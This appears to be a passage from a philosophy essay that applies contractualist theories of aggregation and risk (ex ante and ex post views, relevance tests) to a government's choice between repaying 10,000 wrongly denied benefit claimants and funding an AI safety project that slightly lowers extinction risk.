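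The technician's claim still takes priority, but for a different reason. Scanlon thinks claims add up only if they are relevant to the decision, and a stranger's brief enjoyment of a match isn't relevant to whether to relieve someone's agony. If the company has promised viewers an uninterrupted match, the technician's pain cancels that obligation, so the viewers have no claims left to add up. Scanlon has no general account of relevance, or of how many lesser burdens outweigh a greater one.

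Curran describes a test that draws on work by Alex Voorhoeve. A smaller claim is relevant only if the person who has it could permissibly refuse to give it up to spare someone else the larger harm. You may refuse to become quadriplegic to save a stranger's life, so the claims of ten people facing quadriplegia can together outweigh one person's claim to be saved from death. But you would have to accept a headache to save a life, so no number of headaches can outweigh a death. To apply the test to the government's choice, we need to know how strong a claim someone has against a very small risk of a very large harm.

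### Comparing prospects beforehand

One answer is to compare people's claims based on their prospects before anyone knows what will happen, which philosophers call the ex ante view. According to *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, this means satisfying the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on the policy's expected value to that person. Frick (2015) defends a version of this view in *Contractualism and social risk*, under the subtitle "How to count the numbers without aggregating".

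A vaccination example shows why the view is attractive. Suppose a disease will leave every child in a country deaf, and a vaccine will prevent this but kill one child in a million. Beforehand, every child has far better prospects with the vaccine, so no child has a good objection to it, even though at least one child will probably die.

In the government's choice, each of the 10,000 has a claim worth $20,000 and everyone else has a claim worth $100. The 10,000 win by 200 to one. (They too would benefit from the safety project, but this reduces their claims only to $19,900.)

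The result depends heavily on what people know. Suppose the system will cut off 10,000 out of ten million claimants and nobody can predict which. Each claimant then has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $20,000, so each claim is worth only $20 and the safety project takes priority, even though as many people will lose their income as before. Suikkanen objects more generally, in *Ex Ante and Ex Post Contractualism*, that the ex ante view gives moral significance to irrelevant information about who people are.

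Bastian Steuwer's *Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes to avoid this problem by discounting claims for objective chance but not for our ignorance. If the claimants' files already determine whom the software will reject, 10,000 of them have undiscounted claims, although nobody can name them. But the same proposal could strengthen the claims on the other side. Whether a planned AI system would turn against people may already depend on undiscovered facts about its design. If it would, and the safety project would stop it, everyone alive has an undiscounted claim to the project. The government can't find this out in time, so it can't use the proposal to decide.

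A worse problem is that the ex ante view gives too little weight to numbers. If the benefits system were going to cut off only one person, her claim to $20,000 would still outweigh anyone else's claim to $100. Suppose the safety project, instead of preventing extinction, would remove a food contaminant that is certain to kill 80,000 people scattered around the world. Each person's risk is again 0.001%, so a government that only ever satisfied the strongest claim would protect one woman's income and let 80,000 people die. John (2014), in *Risk, Contractualism, and Rose's "Prevention Paradox"*, finds that the ex ante view fits many of our intuitions about when to help those most at risk rather than the greater number. But John also doubts that it can supply a whole ethics of risk, which seems right.

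### Comparing complaints afterwards

The ex post view considers the complaints people would have once the outcome was known. In *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss*, Zameska (2025) adopts the simplest version of this view, which gives a complaint full weight however unlikely it was to arise. Death is worse than losing an income, so under this version the safety project would take priority even if it cut the risk of extinction by one in a trillion.

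The simple version is far too cautious. Curran imagines a new flight path that would save many passengers a lot of time but cross an island whose only inhabitant would face a tiny chance of being killed by a falling plane. If we counted that death in full, we could never allow the flights. Most people who favour the ex post view therefore discount each complaint according to how unlikely the harm is. Curran multiplies the complaint by how much the action changes the chance of the harm.

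It then matters whether people would die separately or together. Moreno compares 1,000 people on a ship that may sink with 1,000 people who have a dangerous disease. In each case, we can lower everyone's chance of dying by one in a thousand, which saves one life in expectation. But the passengers will live or die together, so our help has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving anyone. The patients' fates are independent, so our help has an over 60% chance of saving at least one of them.

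The food contaminant resembles the disease. If the government leaves it in place, about 80,000 people will die, and each will have a complaint of death at almost full strength. These complaints are far stronger than those of the 10,000. Extinction resembles the ship, because either everyone dies or nobody does. The safety project therefore addresses 8 billion complaints of death, each multiplied by a probability of one in 100,000. Each is worth $100, as on the ex ante view, so the 10,000 again have the stronger complaints.

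Curran reaches this conclusion in a similar case. Arthur, a philanthropist, can pay for an operation that will almost certainly save ten dying patients, or he can fund AI security research that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing 100 million people from one in a million to one in two million. The research saves 50 lives in expectation, but Arthur can't justify it to the ten patients by saying that other people will die if he treats them, because he is almost certain that nobody else will. Moreno likewise concludes that people who reject adding up people's claims have little reason to concentrate on the far future, since extinction and badly aligned AI would affect everyone at once. Rethink Priorities' *If contractualism, then AMF* applies contractualism to charitable giving and, as its title indicates, concludes in favour of the Against Malaria Foundation.

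One could defend the safety project by deciding which complaints are relevant before discounting them. The 8 billion complaints of death would then be relevant, and together they would still amount to 80,000 deaths after the discount. Curran replies that with this order we would have to ban the flights, because a passenger's convenience isn't relevant when weighed against an undiscounted death.

The ex post view treats extinction and the contaminant very differently, which is hard to accept even with Curran's order. Each person faces the same risk from both, and the expected number of deaths is the same. It would be strange to tell someone that her claim to protection is weaker because everybody else would die with her. Curran answers that what matters is the justification we can give to the people we fail to help, not expected numbers in themselves. But Curran also admits that the argument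 may count against much ordinary preparation for natural disasters. A plausible theory should require us to save the man on the track and also permit us to work on catastrophic risks, and Curran suspects that no consistent theory does both.

Suikkanen proposes counting the risks people have to live under as well as the harms that occur. The 8 billion would then have a complaint even if no catastrophe happened. But this changes little in the government's choice, because the extra risk to each of them is still only 0.001%.

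### If the project cuts the risk by one in 100

Now suppose the same money would lower the chance of extinction by one percentage point. The project would avert 80 million expected deaths, and if we value a life at $10 million, it would be worth $100,000 to each person.

| Method | Cut of one in 100,000 | Cut of one in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Adding up expected harm | Safety project, by 4,000 to 1 | Safety project, by 4 million to 1 |
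| Ex ante, strongest claim | The 10,000, by 200 to 1 | Safety project, by 5 to 1 |
| Ex post, undiscounted | Safety project | Safety project |
| Ex post, discounted, strongest claim | The 10,000, by 200 to 1 | Safety project, by 5 to 1 |

Every method now favours the safety project. Under the ex ante view and the discounted ex post view, this is because one person's claim to the project is now five times as strong as one person's claim to an income, not because so many people would benefit. Moreno accepts that people who reject adding up claims can support work to prevent extinction if it is likely enough to succeed.

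Curran points out that the complaints are weak because we can lower the risk only slightly, whether it is high or low, so the overall size of the danger doesn't decide between the two claims.

If we compare claims only in pairs, the project wins once it cuts the risk by more than one in 500. If relevant claims can add up, a smaller cut is enough. A cut of one in 1,000 is worth $10,000 to each person, half of what each of the 10,000 would lose. Claims of that size must be relevant, and there are 8 billion of them. A cut of one in 100,000 is a harder case. Curran describes Harry, who sees a child choking on the far side of a fairly dangerous road. Harry has to cross, so his tiny risk of death isn't relevant to the child's probable death. You would probably also have to accept a one-in-100,000 risk of death to save a stranger from wrongly losing $20,000, since that is like paying $100 to save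 someone from ruin. If so, that risk isn't relevant to the stranger's loss either. But this is less obvious than Harry's case, because the 10,000 would lose an income and not, like Curran's patients, their lives.

We might also think that being wronged by a public office is ten times as bad as losing the same money by bad luck. Each of the 10,000 would then have a claim worth $200,000, and even a claim to a one-in-100 cut in risk, worth $100,000, would lose in a strict pairwise comparison. But a $100,000 claim is surely relevant to a $200,000 one, so the number of people on each side would settle the choice in favor of the safety project.

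The comparison so far assumes that the choice is made only once. Scanlon thinks we should assess general principles rather than single acts, partly because small effects on one person add up. He cites Derek Parfit's example of pollution, where each act may shorten your life by less than a minute but many such acts together do you serious harm. The same could be true of declining safety projects. If a government turned down 1,000 projects that would each have cut the risk by one in 100,000, and their effects would have added up, everyone would be left with a 1% greater chance of being killed. Each person's complaint against that policy would be worth $100,000, compared with the $20,000 that the policy saves each of the 10,000 people it protects. Those 10,000 would therefore have the weaker claim when the policy is assessed as a whole, even though they would win each decision taken separately.

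This is a serious problem for comparing claims one decision at a time, though there may not be 1,000 such projects. But Scanlon also stresses people's need for security, and a right to an income provides no security if the government can override it whenever it finds a slightly better use for the money. A government could take account of both points by reserving a steady share of its budget for catastrophic risk, without using money it needs to stop its own offices from wronging people.

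### Known victims, timing, poverty and repair

People will often spend more to rescue one trapped miner than to install equipment that would save several unknown miners later. The later miners are statistical victims, meaning we can predict how many will die but not who. If the 10,000 have already received warning letters, they are known victims, and their stories will attract far more sympathy than a 0.001% change in everyone's risk.

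Zameska gives a limited defence of this preference. Suppose you must either fire a revolver with one of its six chambers loaded at a person in front of you, or destroy a closed box that has a one-in-six chance of containing someone. The chance of a death is the same, but Zameska would destroy the box, because the person in front of you certainly exists and is owed a justification, while the box may contain nobody to owe one to. Even if the box might contain 100 people, this argument still seems to favour destroying it, which Zameska regards as a problem for contractualism generally.

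Even if Zameska's argument succeeds, it gives the 10,000 no advantage over the 8 billion, who also certainly exist. They are all in the position of the person facing the revolver. So whether we know the victims' names should count for almost nothing here. The argument does weaken the claims of future people, who may never exist.

Timing by itself shouldn't count for much either. In *Bednets versus Rocket Ships*, Hupfer reports William MacAskill's example of a hiker who drops glass on a path and leaves it there. The hiker harms whoever steps on it, however much later that happens. We also shouldn't give wrongs already under way extra weight for being certain, as people tend to do, because all the methods above already account for certainty. If exposing people to a risk can wrong them, catastrophic AI risk may also be a wrong already under way.

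It matters who is doing the wrong. If the government runs the benefits system, it has a fairly strong reason to put the 10,000 first. That reason is weaker if a private employer runs the system, and it disappears if the government is also building the dangerous AI. Timing can also matter. If the safety project could wait a year, the government should stop the benefits system now, but a project that has to happen before a particular model is released may not be possible later.

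People who depend on benefits are usually poor, so losing $20,000 harms them more than it would most others. Scanlon is inclined to agree with Parfit that a person's reason to want help can be stronger the worse off they would be without it. Suppose we therefore triple the weight of the losses to the 10,000 people, to $60,000 each. When the project cuts the risk by one in 100,000, their individual claims were already stronger than the opposing ones, and are now 600 times as strong. When it cuts the risk by one in 100, their claims are still weaker, though by less than before.

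Hupfer adds that the choice tends to recur. If money goes to the future every time, people in need today may end up systematically neglected, even if no single decision does them much harm. Poverty is therefore a reason to favor the 10,000, but only a moderately strong one, because the poor would die in a catastrophe too, and a child killed in one at age ten would be among the worst-off people of all.

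The possibility of repair favours the safety project, since the government can repay the 10,000 later but can't compensate anyone for extinction. We shouldn't simply add irreversibility to the badness of death, because it is already part of what makes death so bad. But repayment does reduce the loss to the 10,000. Suppose the government could guarantee full repayment within a year, so that each of them lost only $2,000 in distress and inconvenience. A strict pairwise comparison would then favour the safety project if it cut the risk by more than one in 5,000, instead of one in 500. A cut of one in 100,000 would still fall well short.

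The guarantee also has to be believable, and the Dutch repair operation missed most of the deadlines set by judges. If 1% of the 10,000 die each year and repayment takes ten years, more than 950 of them will die waiting. Paying their heirs won't undo what happened to them, and others will have lost homes or years with their children. Those losses are smaller than extinction but just as permanent. The ex ante view is also a poor basis for promising to pay later, because *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that it can't explain why people harmed by a useful but risky practice should receive reasonable compensation. A government that plans to fund the safety project first and repay the 10,000 afterwards should therefore set aside their money and fix the payment date in law before it starts.
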